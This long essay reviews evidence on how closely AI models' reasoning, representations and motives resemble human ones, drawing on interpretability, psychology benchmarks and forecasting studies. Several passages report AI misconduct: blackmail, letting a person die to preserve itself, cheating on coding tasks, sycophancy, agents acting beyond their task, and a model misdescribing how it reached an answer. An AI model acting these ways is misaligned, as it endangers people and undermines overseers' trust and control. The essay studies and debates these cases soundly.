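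In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was tossing a coin. If it landed heads, the model would work out a simple probability with dice, and if tails, it would plan how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the version from before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as a model that was only simulating a fair coin would. Post-training had therefore evidently let the Assistant's preferences affect text that was not the Assistant's. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or they may only carry over from the Assistant to other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the test can distinguish between these explanations.

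### The claim that AI drives are alien

Yudkowsky and Soares think attention to the persona is misplaced. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the site for their book, they note that ChatGPT says nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourages them itself. They write that what matters is the machinery that chooses which persona to present, and what drives that machinery.

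*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* claims that AIs' drives point in "alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". An AI that really wants to help and one with stranger drives would both behave well in typical cases, so the paper draws its examples from unusual ones. These include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks. The paper also cites Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots that drove users to delusion and suicide.

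Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They also argue that nobody should believe friendly AIs are hiding alien motives without specific evidence. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without evidence either.

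Barnett and his co-authors are right that the list is poor evidence of alien drives, but it isn't good evidence of human ones either. A system that learned from human text would probably misbehave in recognisably human ways whatever drove it. The comparison with the colleague also assumes part of what is in dispute. We trust him largely because we know a lot about human beings, and the question is whether that knowledge applies to an AI. Still, Barnett and his co-authors make a fair complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because training produced it, yet count bad behaviour in favour of their theory even when it looks human. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if they named something that current models would do if the theory were false.

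One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today is weak evidence. Another called the alien preferences a distraction, because people already want different things and a single superintelligent human could be disastrous for everyone else.

Joe Carlsmith questions the claim on different grounds in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He argues that pretraining on a vast amount of human content plausibly gives models many human-like representations. Models have to learn early what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still expect alien motives. They say that even if an AI had a suitable concept of goodness, nobody would know how to make it reliably pursue that concept and nothing else.

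### What Pachocki meant by an alien mind

Pachocki, who works at a leading AI company, has since used the word "alien" too. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that machine intelligence comes from a "fundamentally different process" from human intelligence, and that we therefore cannot assume it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a human would.

This is more cautious than his title. Pachocki does not claim that current models have alien motives, and he says in the same essay that they can simulate aspects of human behaviour. His argument is a reason not to assume that models think like humans, but it is not enough to conclude that they don't. Different processes sometimes reach similar results, as Deep Blue's human-looking pawn sacrifice showed.

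Pachocki gives an example of this kind of failure from an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The agents failed to generalise as the developers wanted, but it is less clear that they failed in an inhuman way, since plenty of people also follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose.

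In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take Pachocki to be talking about the origin of AI and its unusual mix of abilities. They distinguish this from AI having alien goals. They also distinguish it from a stronger possibility they propose themselves, that a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and they support this possibility with a mathematical argument. All finite descriptions can be put in a list, but an idealised network's internal states have too many possible properties for any list, even an infinite one, so some of these properties have no description. They acknowledge that this does not show that any trained model uses such a property. The same argument would apply to an idealised human brain, so by itself it is no reason to think AI is stranger than we are.

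### What heavy reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for getting a high score. A common version of reinforcement learning is designed to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, *β* *D*(*Q*‖*Q*₀), for moving away from *Q*₀, the model before reinforcement learning. *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best solution gives each output *y* a probability proportional to *Q*₀(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*), where *r*(*y*) is the reward for that output.

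Suppose the earlier model solves a problem the way people would 99% of the time and uses a strange method the other 1%. The strange method earns one more unit of reward. If *β* is 1, its share rises only to about 3%, but if *β* is 0.1, it rises to more than 99%. Human-like reasoning should therefore persist where human methods score about as well as any others, or where developers heavily penalize departures from them.

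Marks and colleagues give some reasons to expect the persona to survive too. Most post-training consists of conversations in which the model has to do what a knowledgeable, helpful person would. Reusing a character it can already simulate is simpler than developing a new kind of agent from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. They also say they did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025 as post-training grew, though this is only an informal impression.

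They are less sure about the future, because it is unclear how much post-training can teach from scratch. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in the pretraining data, but another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles. New abilities might not come with a human character. A model might also become less persona-like if its job were to interpret data from industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories at once, since nobody in the training text has done that.

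Pachocki is more worried, because he thinks methods that select a good persona don't hold up well under further training. If developers train a model whose thoughts are generally well-meaning hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, it can learn to bend those thoughts to suit the goal. He says this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, but gives no details. Motivated reasoning like this is a very human failing, so a model could drift away from its original character and still sound like a person.

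None of this would necessarily make the model worse at modelling people. A system rewarded for negotiating with customers or getting a human reviewer's approval still has to predict what those people will say. Reinforcement learning could preserve or even improve that ability while changing what the system uses it for.

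## How closely machine reasoning resembles human reasoning

Arguments about training can suggest how much an AI will resemble us, but only measurements of trained models can confirm it. Most of these measurements are of behaviour, because researchers need only a set of questions and some people to answer them to compare a model's answers with ours. To study representations or reasoning steps, they have to look inside the network. There is very little good evidence about models' motives.

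### Human mistakes that came and went

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately say 10, which would bring the total to $1.20. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave puzzles of this kind to a series of OpenAI's models. Among the early models, larger ones gave the tempting wrong answer more often. ChatGPT usually answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped it from working through the problem in writing.

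Models therefore began making the human-like mistake once they were capable enough to, and stopped as they improved further. This makes such mistakes a poor measure of how closely machine reasoning resembles human reasoning. Any two systems that are good at arithmetic will give the same answer to the question about the ball, however differently they think.

Later work suggests that post-training makes models less like people in other ways too. A study by Binz and others, cited in Oh and Gobet's *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), found that post-training made models behave less like people across model families, sizes and training objectives.

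### Questions without a right answer

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the experiments involve questions with no answer key, such as how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to an accident, so a model can match people only by judging as they do. For each experiment, a single file generated both the web page for human participants and the prompt for the models, so people and models received closely matched instructions and choices.

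The main score was *R*², here the squared correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers. The researchers estimated how well people agree with one another by splitting the participants in half and comparing the halves. They also measured how much the full distribution of answers differed between models and people, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Type of experiment | Best model's *R*² | Human *R*² | Best model's divergence | Human divergence |
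|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

An *R*² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which is substantial but well below the human figure of about 0.96. It may also overstate how closely the models match people, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings. If people rated the blame of three drivers at 2, 4 and 6, a model that rated them at 5, 6 and 7 would have a correlation of 1.

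The divergence score takes the level into account, but it partly tests how well a model can describe people's answers. People's answers vary a lot, whereas a model asked the same question repeatedly gives nearly the same answer each time, so the researchers asked each model to state how the answers would be spread out. A model could describe how people disagree about blame without judging blame as any of them does.

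Wu and colleagues considered whether the models differ from people only because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments had accuracy figures. In those, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.73, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely in the experiments where it did better relative to them. These results are only weak evidence against that explanation, because the researchers deliberately chose experiments in which people do close to the best possible, and such experiments are unlikely to reveal a pattern like the one in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

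Faulty human data do not explain the gap either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

Larger models resembled people more, though this resemblance improved much more slowly than performance on mathematics and coding tests. Among models whose weights are public, newer ones were not significantly more human-like on text or images once the researchers allowed for size. These results are compatible with the finding that post-training makes models less human-like, because a large model can still resemble people more than a small one after both have been post-trained.

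How closely models resembled people also varied greatly within a topic. The same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, sometimes even within the same paper. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will judge a new case, such as whether a man who insulted his colleague owes her an apology.

### A model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to make a model more human-like by training it on what people did in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. In one example, a participant chooses a certain 3 points over an 80% chance of 4.

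The researchers built a model named Centaur from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights. They left these weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They then trained the new weights to predict the participants' responses, with no penalty for errors in predicting the rest of the text.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Both steps used the pretraining penalty, −log *p*, where *p* was now the probability the model gave to a person's actual choice instead of to the next token. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Llama's was 0.58 (about 56%), and that of the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks was 0.56 (about 57%). Among the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model, Centaur beat that model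 in all but one.

Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. In one, which replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, its penalty was 0.51, lower than Llama's 0.63. Another used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur still predicted people's answers better than Llama, with a penalty of 1.65 compared with 1.92.

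### Task or shortcut

People in these experiments often repeat themselves, so a model might predict their next choice from their previous ones alone. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by removing the task instructions, replacing them with misleading ones, or leaving only the choices. According to Oh and Gobet, Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions. However, Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that the test covered only four tasks, that Centaur still did best with the full text, and that Liu and Ding did not address its success in new situations.

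Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on smaller models, which they had trained on the same data. They gave eight models edited versions of 27 experiments and measured how much of the learned information survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − edited penalty) / (ln *k* − original penalty)

Here *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the penalty for guessing at random. With two options, ln *k* is 0.69. If the penalty rose from 0.44 to 0.48 when the instructions were removed, *R* would be about 0.84. A score below zero means the model did worse than guessing.

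| What the model received | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what participants saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and the past choices only | −0.26 |

The small loss from removing the instructions supports that part of Liu and Ding's result. A model that has seen many sessions of the same experiment can probably recognise it without being told the rules. But the models also relied on what the participants saw and were told, which copying past choices cannot explain. The negative scores may exaggerate this reliance, because the edited text was unlike anything in the models' training and may have confused them.

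Oh and Gobet also found that all fourteen of their trained models beat the best ordinary language model in the study on the experiments in the training data, but only three beat it on eighteen new experiments. Much of what the models had learned from Psych-101 was evidently specific to its experiments and did not carry over to human choice in general.

### Why good predictions do not establish human reasoning

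Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines a hundred times and switches on about every tenth turn. A rule that always predicts that she will repeat her last choice will be right about 90% of the time. But if the same rule were used to play the game, it would choose the same machine all hundred times. A better rule would repeat the last choice with a probability of 0.9, so it would switch about as often as she does. It would still leave out her reason for switching, which was that the machine had stopped paying.

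Letting Centaur play by itself is a harder test than asking it to predict, because it can no longer correct itself against a real person's choices. When Binz and colleagues did this with a slot-machine task, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average to the human participants' 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports worse results. In a task where the better option changed partway through, some runs of Centaur never adapted. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, kept applying the old rule much more often than people do. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests by Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction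 times were also very different from ours.

Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't show how the model produced it, as an example from Binz and colleagues' article illustrates. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers wrote a one-line formula that combined two rules of thumb, counting the favourable ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. On a standard measure where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights, scored 72.5. They predicted people's choices about equally well, but two such different models can't both work the way people do, and possibly neither does.

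Some critics deny that Centaur models cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it would fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not, and so models only behaviour. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players of economic games with 64% accuracy but artificial players with only 35%. This shows that Centaur is tuned to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a similar network trained on artificial players might predict them better than it predicts people.

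*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) objects that Centaur performs only one task, finishing a story about somebody in an experiment. It argues that an imaginary demon comparing Centaur's 160 experiments in pairs would find all 12,720 pairs identical. This is a fair description of what Centaur does with text, but a human participant's 160 tasks also look identical when each is described as reading a screen and pressing keys. Such a description leaves out what happens between the reading and the key presses, which is what the dispute is about.

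*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more narrowly that copying people's behaviour does not establish a shared mechanism. Oh and Gobet agree, although their results count against the charge that such models use a shortcut. They recommend using the models to estimate the noise ceiling, the limit on how well any theory could predict people's choices. If a psychologist's theory has a penalty of 0.56 and Centaur has a lower one of 0.44, then people's choices contain some pattern that the theory has missed, whether or not Centaur thinks like a person.

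### Do networks sort the world as we do?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, networks trained on different data and for different purposes represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. One test uses a set of captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others that an image network represents most similarly. They then find the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. The score is the fraction of those captions that belong to the ten photographs, so two matches would give 0.2.

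Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with image networks, but the agreement score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference. Pierucci and colleagues describe a later challenge by Gröger and others, who corrected for the effect of model size on such scores. After the correction, the evidence for overall convergence was much weaker, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Two networks may therefore agree that a spaniel is similar to a terrier while arranging animals, vehicles and furniture quite differently.

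Agreement between networks would support the idea that a shared world produces shared concepts, but networks that agree with one another could still differ from us. To compare a language model with a brain, researchers scan people as they read sentences, give the model the same sentences, and fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activity. They then test the formula on new sentences. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word also gave better predictions of brain activity.

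A formula of this kind has thousands of adjustable numbers, so its predictions may rely on something simple, such as the length or position of a sentence, that affects both the brain and the model. Differences between models can also be very small. Binz and colleagues report that training on human choices made Centaur's internal activity more like human brain activity. But in a test on five people who each read 1,000 short sentences, the average correlation rose by only 0.007, and the range of plausible values extended almost to zero.

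Reading times give a more direct comparison, because people slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers use the training penalty for a word to measure how unexpected it was for a model, then check how well these penalties predict where readers slow down. Among small models, those that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that larger models did worse. Part of the reason seems to be that large models have memorised too much. Suppose a sentence mentions a little-known composer. If a model gives his surname a probability of one half, the penalty is only 1 bit. For a reader who would have given it one in a thousand, the equivalent figure is about 10 bits, so the model's low penalty fails to predict that she will slow down.

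Pretraining first brings a model closer to human readers and later takes it past them. Yet Oh and Gobet cite work by Gao and others in which models without post-training matched human brain activity more closely as they got larger. Both findings can be true, because a model could represent a sentence much as a reader does and still have learned far more names.

### Looking for concepts we do not have

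Most studies of representations look for concepts that people already have. Pierucci and colleagues think this introduces a bias. To train a detector for flattery inside a network, for example, researchers need examples that somebody has labelled as flattery. Researchers have found many human concepts in networks this way, but the method reveals little about what other concepts the networks have.

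One proposal is to search for xeno-representations, meaning distinctions that people have no concept for. To qualify, a pattern inside the model would have to meet three conditions: researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it has a consistent effect on what the model does, and attempts to describe it in human terms keep failing or giving different answers.

The first two conditions are ordinary good practice. The third is more difficult, because a failed description may only mean that nobody has thought of the right one yet. Physicists had no concept of entropy until the nineteenth century, but anyone who called it permanently beyond human understanding in 1800 would have been wrong. Still, the proposal can be tested, and some existing systems make it plausible. Researchers have trained networks on readings from electronic noses, whose sensors respond to chemicals quite differently from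 human noses. Such a network might reliably sort smells into groups that no language has words for.

A xeno-representation, meaning one that humans lack, would make a network less like us without necessarily making it worse at understanding us. For example, an AI could understand and use the concept of an insult as we do, while also drawing many distinctions that we don't.

### How a model adds two numbers

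In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model instead used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

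The model's explanation came from human writing about arithmetic, but its method was whatever had worked during training. It therefore described human-like reasoning while using different steps. A chain of thought may likewise describe a standard human method that the network isn't using.

The model's reasoning partly resembles ours here. People also estimate, and most of us know without carrying that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. People also give false accounts of their own thinking, as the shoppers who preferred the right-hand nightgown did.

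The same research found steps much closer to those a person might report. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. But their methods gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those may be the prompts where the model's reasoning is easiest for people to follow.

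Pierucci and colleagues summarise a July 2026 study by Gurnee and others that may help explain why models can report some of their steps and not others. Gurnee and others identified patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in a model's output. They call the set of these patterns J-space and describe it as a form of global workspace. In psychology, global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and that the information we can talk about is the small amount that becomes available to all of them.

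If the comparison is right, models and people share a feature of their overall organisation, which would be a deeper similarity than giving similar answers. But the researchers found the patterns by looking for activity that affects the model's words, which any system that produces words must have. The theory also requires that many different processes can use the same information. The finding concerns how a model makes its thoughts available for speech, so the reasoning steps could still be as unlike ours as the two paths for addition are.

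### Reproducing one person's way of thinking

Averaging many people's answers may hide how each person reasons. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reproduce how a particular researcher approaches problems. They gave models a prominent AI researcher's earlier papers and asked them to work on a problem from a topic the researcher had since moved into. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, such as whether it framed the problem as the researcher would.

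The researcher's earlier papers hardly helped. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 for framing without them and 3.02 with them, while another researcher's papers lowered the score to 2.74. The score rose to 3.55 only when the model received the researcher's papers on the new topic. This suggests that the model mostly picked up the papers' content, and very little of a style of thinking that carries over between topics.

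The evidence is indirect because researchers write and polish the introductions to scientific papers after the work is done. A researcher who solved a problem by luck may describe an orderly path to the solution. Like Claude's account of addition, a published introduction may be a better guide to how people explain their thinking than to how they think.

### Why the evidence about motives is thin

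Centaur shows that a system can easily be trained to reproduce the effects of a motive it may not have. The participant who preferred 3 certain points turned down an 80% chance of 4, which is worth 3.2 points on average. The points counted towards her pay, and she presumably disliked the risk of getting nothing. Centaur predicts such choices well, although it has nothing to gain from the points.

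In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences in ordinary models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The choices of larger models were more consistent with a single ranking. A stable ranking is some evidence of a preference, but a model could also produce one by learning what a certain kind of person would choose. The coin-toss experiment that Marks and colleagues describe is stronger evidence, but it left open whether the preference belonged to the persona or to the network behind it.

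A good test would distinguish having a motive from describing one. Hunger, for example, makes people search for food, notice it sooner and stop eating when they are full, whether or not they mention being hungry. To show that a model has a comparable motive, researchers would need to find an internal state that leads it towards the same goal in many different tasks, including ones where human text gives no hint of what to do. They would then need to change that state and see whether the model's goals also changed. Research on sycophancy has begun to do this by changing models' internal patterns and observing the effect on their replies. But flattery can be a habit of speech without a motive behind it, and nobody has shown that a model flatters because it wants approval.

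### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some recent papers emphasise similarities between models and people, and others emphasise differences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) argues that a simple training objective does not rule out real cognition, citing evidence that networks contain circuits for multi-step reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind. It compares sensing a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud.

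These positions are closer than they sound. Keller and Eisenmann accept that models differ from people, and Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of AI may be correct. Both could agree about every step of the two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59. They would also expect the same answer to the next sum, though they might disagree about whether to call the process reasoning or calculation.

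Lin thinks that many disputes about whether machines reason like humans come from confusing competence with agency. For example, a publisher's policy may claim, without specifying a task, that language models cannot replicate human critical thinking. Lin would ask which tasks a system can do reliably, and treat whether it has beliefs or desires as a separate question. This distinction helps but doesn't settle every dispute, since two systems may be equally good at familiar tasks and fail in different ways on new ones.

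Keller and Eisenmann use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A person and a model adding 36 and 59 may be solving the same problem, while their physical parts are obviously different. The factual dispute is mostly about the procedure.

Testing a model on new problems can show whether it has memorised its answers or learned a general method, because a model that had only memorised sums would fail on new ones. Tests can also show whether Centaur behaves like a person when it plays by itself. Binz and colleagues found that it did in the tasks they chose, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found important exceptions. Testing Centaur on more tasks would show which result is typical.

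Whether models use concepts that people lack is also a factual question, but current evidence can hardly settle it. Marks and colleagues rely on the many human concepts that researchers have found inside models, and Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers were mostly looking for human concepts. Researchers could make progress by listing the internal patterns that most affect a model's output before trying to name any, and then counting how many they can name.

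## What current AI systems have learned about people

A system that thinks differently from us may still predict us well, so researchers have to test its grasp of people separately from how it thinks. Their tests range from short stories about what somebody believes to live conversations in which an AI tries to change a stranger's mind. A model can succeed on these tests for reasons that have little to do with understanding people. It may have memorized the test from its training text, or it may write more and faster than a human can.

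### Stories about false beliefs

Many tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, resemble the story of Maxi and his chocolate. In one that researchers have given to language models, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. Anyone who keeps track of what Sam knows will say that she expects to find chocolate.

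If the bag is transparent, the label is still wrong, but Sam can see the popcorn, so she no longer has a false belief. A model will get this version wrong if it has only learned that people in such stories believe the label.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that recent language models could solve many false-belief stories. His 2024 paper reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, responded by making small changes to such stories, such as making the bag transparent. An OpenAI model that had solved the original story still answered that Sam expected chocolate. James Strachan and others then compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse than people at spotting a faux pas, apparently because it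 was reluctant to commit itself, not because it failed to work out what the speaker didn't know.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes this research's common finding that models respond to changes in what a character could know, but less reliably than people do, and that minor changes to a story can cause them to make mistakes.

Memorisation would explain Ullman's result, and it could also explain why later models pass his altered stories, which have been online since 2023. To rule this out, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with the same kinds of change. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, coped better with altered stories and prompts than other models did. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the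 right answer rather than acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. A model could still have learned from published discussions that test stories often contain a twist, but it would have to work out what the twist in a new story implied.

AI models still have trouble with longer stories that have more characters and events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the most capable models often pass short tests but remain below human performance on harder ones. It also reports that their scores rose substantially when a separate tool interpreted each story and kept track of what had happened. The tool should not have helped this much if the models' main weakness were reasoning about beliefs. Many of their errors were evidently about the events themselves, so a low score on a long story can be a poor measure of how well a model understands people.

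### From what someone believes to what she does

Knowing what a person believes is useful mainly because it helps to predict what she will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested separately whether models can infer beliefs and whether they can use them to predict behaviour. One of their tests came from *SimpleToM* (2024). In one of its stories, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the supermarket till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

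A small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but it predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Llama was systematically choosing the wrong answer. In Mary's case, it presumably chose what somebody who knew about the mould would do. Young children make a similar egocentric error about Maxi, but they also get his belief wrong.

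Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. The score rose to 69.7% when Saxena and colleagues also trained a few added weights on an answered question before each test question. Much of Llama's failure therefore came from not using information it could state. Showing it answered examples instead raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score for judgements to 14.0%.

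The gap varied by model and test. It ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across three models on these stories, was small on another test, and was reversed for one model on a third test. All three models are small, openly available, and much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how those systems would perform. Averages can also mislead. Llama's overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing, but it combines a nearly perfect result with two very bad ones.

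Games test whether a model can act on its beliefs about someone over many rounds. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and 251 people play two such games. In the first, the participant is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The participant does best by anticipating the employer, a program that adapts to what the participant seems to expect.

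People earned an average of 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The gain may show that GPT-4.1 can anticipate an opponent's choices when prompted, but it is hard to interpret because the same instruction also raised the earnings of a DeepSeek model, whose predictions were no better than chance, and of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Without the instruction, the DeepSeek model had chosen to work in only 1.4% of rounds, so almost anything that made it less repetitive would probably have helped.

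The second game was rock paper scissors against programs of increasing sophistication. The simplest didn't predict the other player's moves, while the most sophisticated accounted for what the player expected it to do. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated. GPT-5 did better, and it beat the human average against every type of opponent.

A memorised story can't explain this, because GPT-5 had to respond to choices its opponent had just made, and the researchers had replaced the names of the moves with arbitrary letters. But the opponent was a program. To succeed, GPT-5 had to work out how many steps ahead the program reasoned, which is only a small part of understanding people. A player could be very good at this and have no idea how a colleague will react to hearing that her report was a waste of time.

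### How groups of people react

Predicting real people is a different task from predicting characters or programs, and the largest tests of it concern people's average responses. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 American survey experiments. Each experiment had shown people different messages and compared their answers. The researchers described an imaginary respondent to GPT-4, gave it one of the messages and asked how that respondent would answer, then repeated this for a representative range of respondents. If the simulated respondents rated a policy 58 on average after reading a message and 54 without it, the predicted effect was 4 points.

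The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85. The version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In it, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, which are hard to match because pooling cancels many of individual forecasters' mistakes. In a second collection, of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower than in the first but similar to those of pooled experts.

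GPT-4's training data may have included reports of some of these experiments, so the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online before the data's cutoff date. The correlations remained high, which is good evidence that the model was not simply recalling results. It could still have been generalising from similar studies, but human experts do that too.

Wu and colleagues checked their own collection of experiments for memorisation in another way, by showing models the materials from published experiments and asking for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact title in 29 of 175 cases. However, how closely it recalled a title was not significantly related to how well its answers matched people's, which suggests that a model can recognise a study without remembering what its participants said.

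In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar match between GPT-4 and 119 human experts in forecasting the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the previous model. One study may happen to suit a particular model, but GPT-3.5 was already fluent, so such a large improvement would be surprising if predicting people's responses required only fluency.

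### What simulated respondents get wrong

GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who did not co-author the study, notes that its estimates in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real effects. The correlation does not measure this error. Researchers could correct the forecasts by halving them, but they would need real results to find the right factor. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so the human forecasts contained information that GPT-4's lacked.

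Simulated respondents also have trouble with effects that depend on the person or situation. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and others repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A warning label has a main effect if it reduces smoking on average, and there is an interaction if it works on light smokers but not on heavy ones. To predict that interaction, a model has to capture how light and heavy smokers differ, as well as how smokers generally respond.

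Results from experiments outside surveys are similarly mixed. Chen and others had a model predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics, and *The AI interviewer* reports that it was about 78% accurate. *Simulating Public Opinion* cites roughly the same accuracy for 319 field experiments, with worse performance on studies of gender and on studies outside Western countries. An accuracy of 78% is more impressive if a simple rule, such as always predicting that the treatment works, would have been right much less often.

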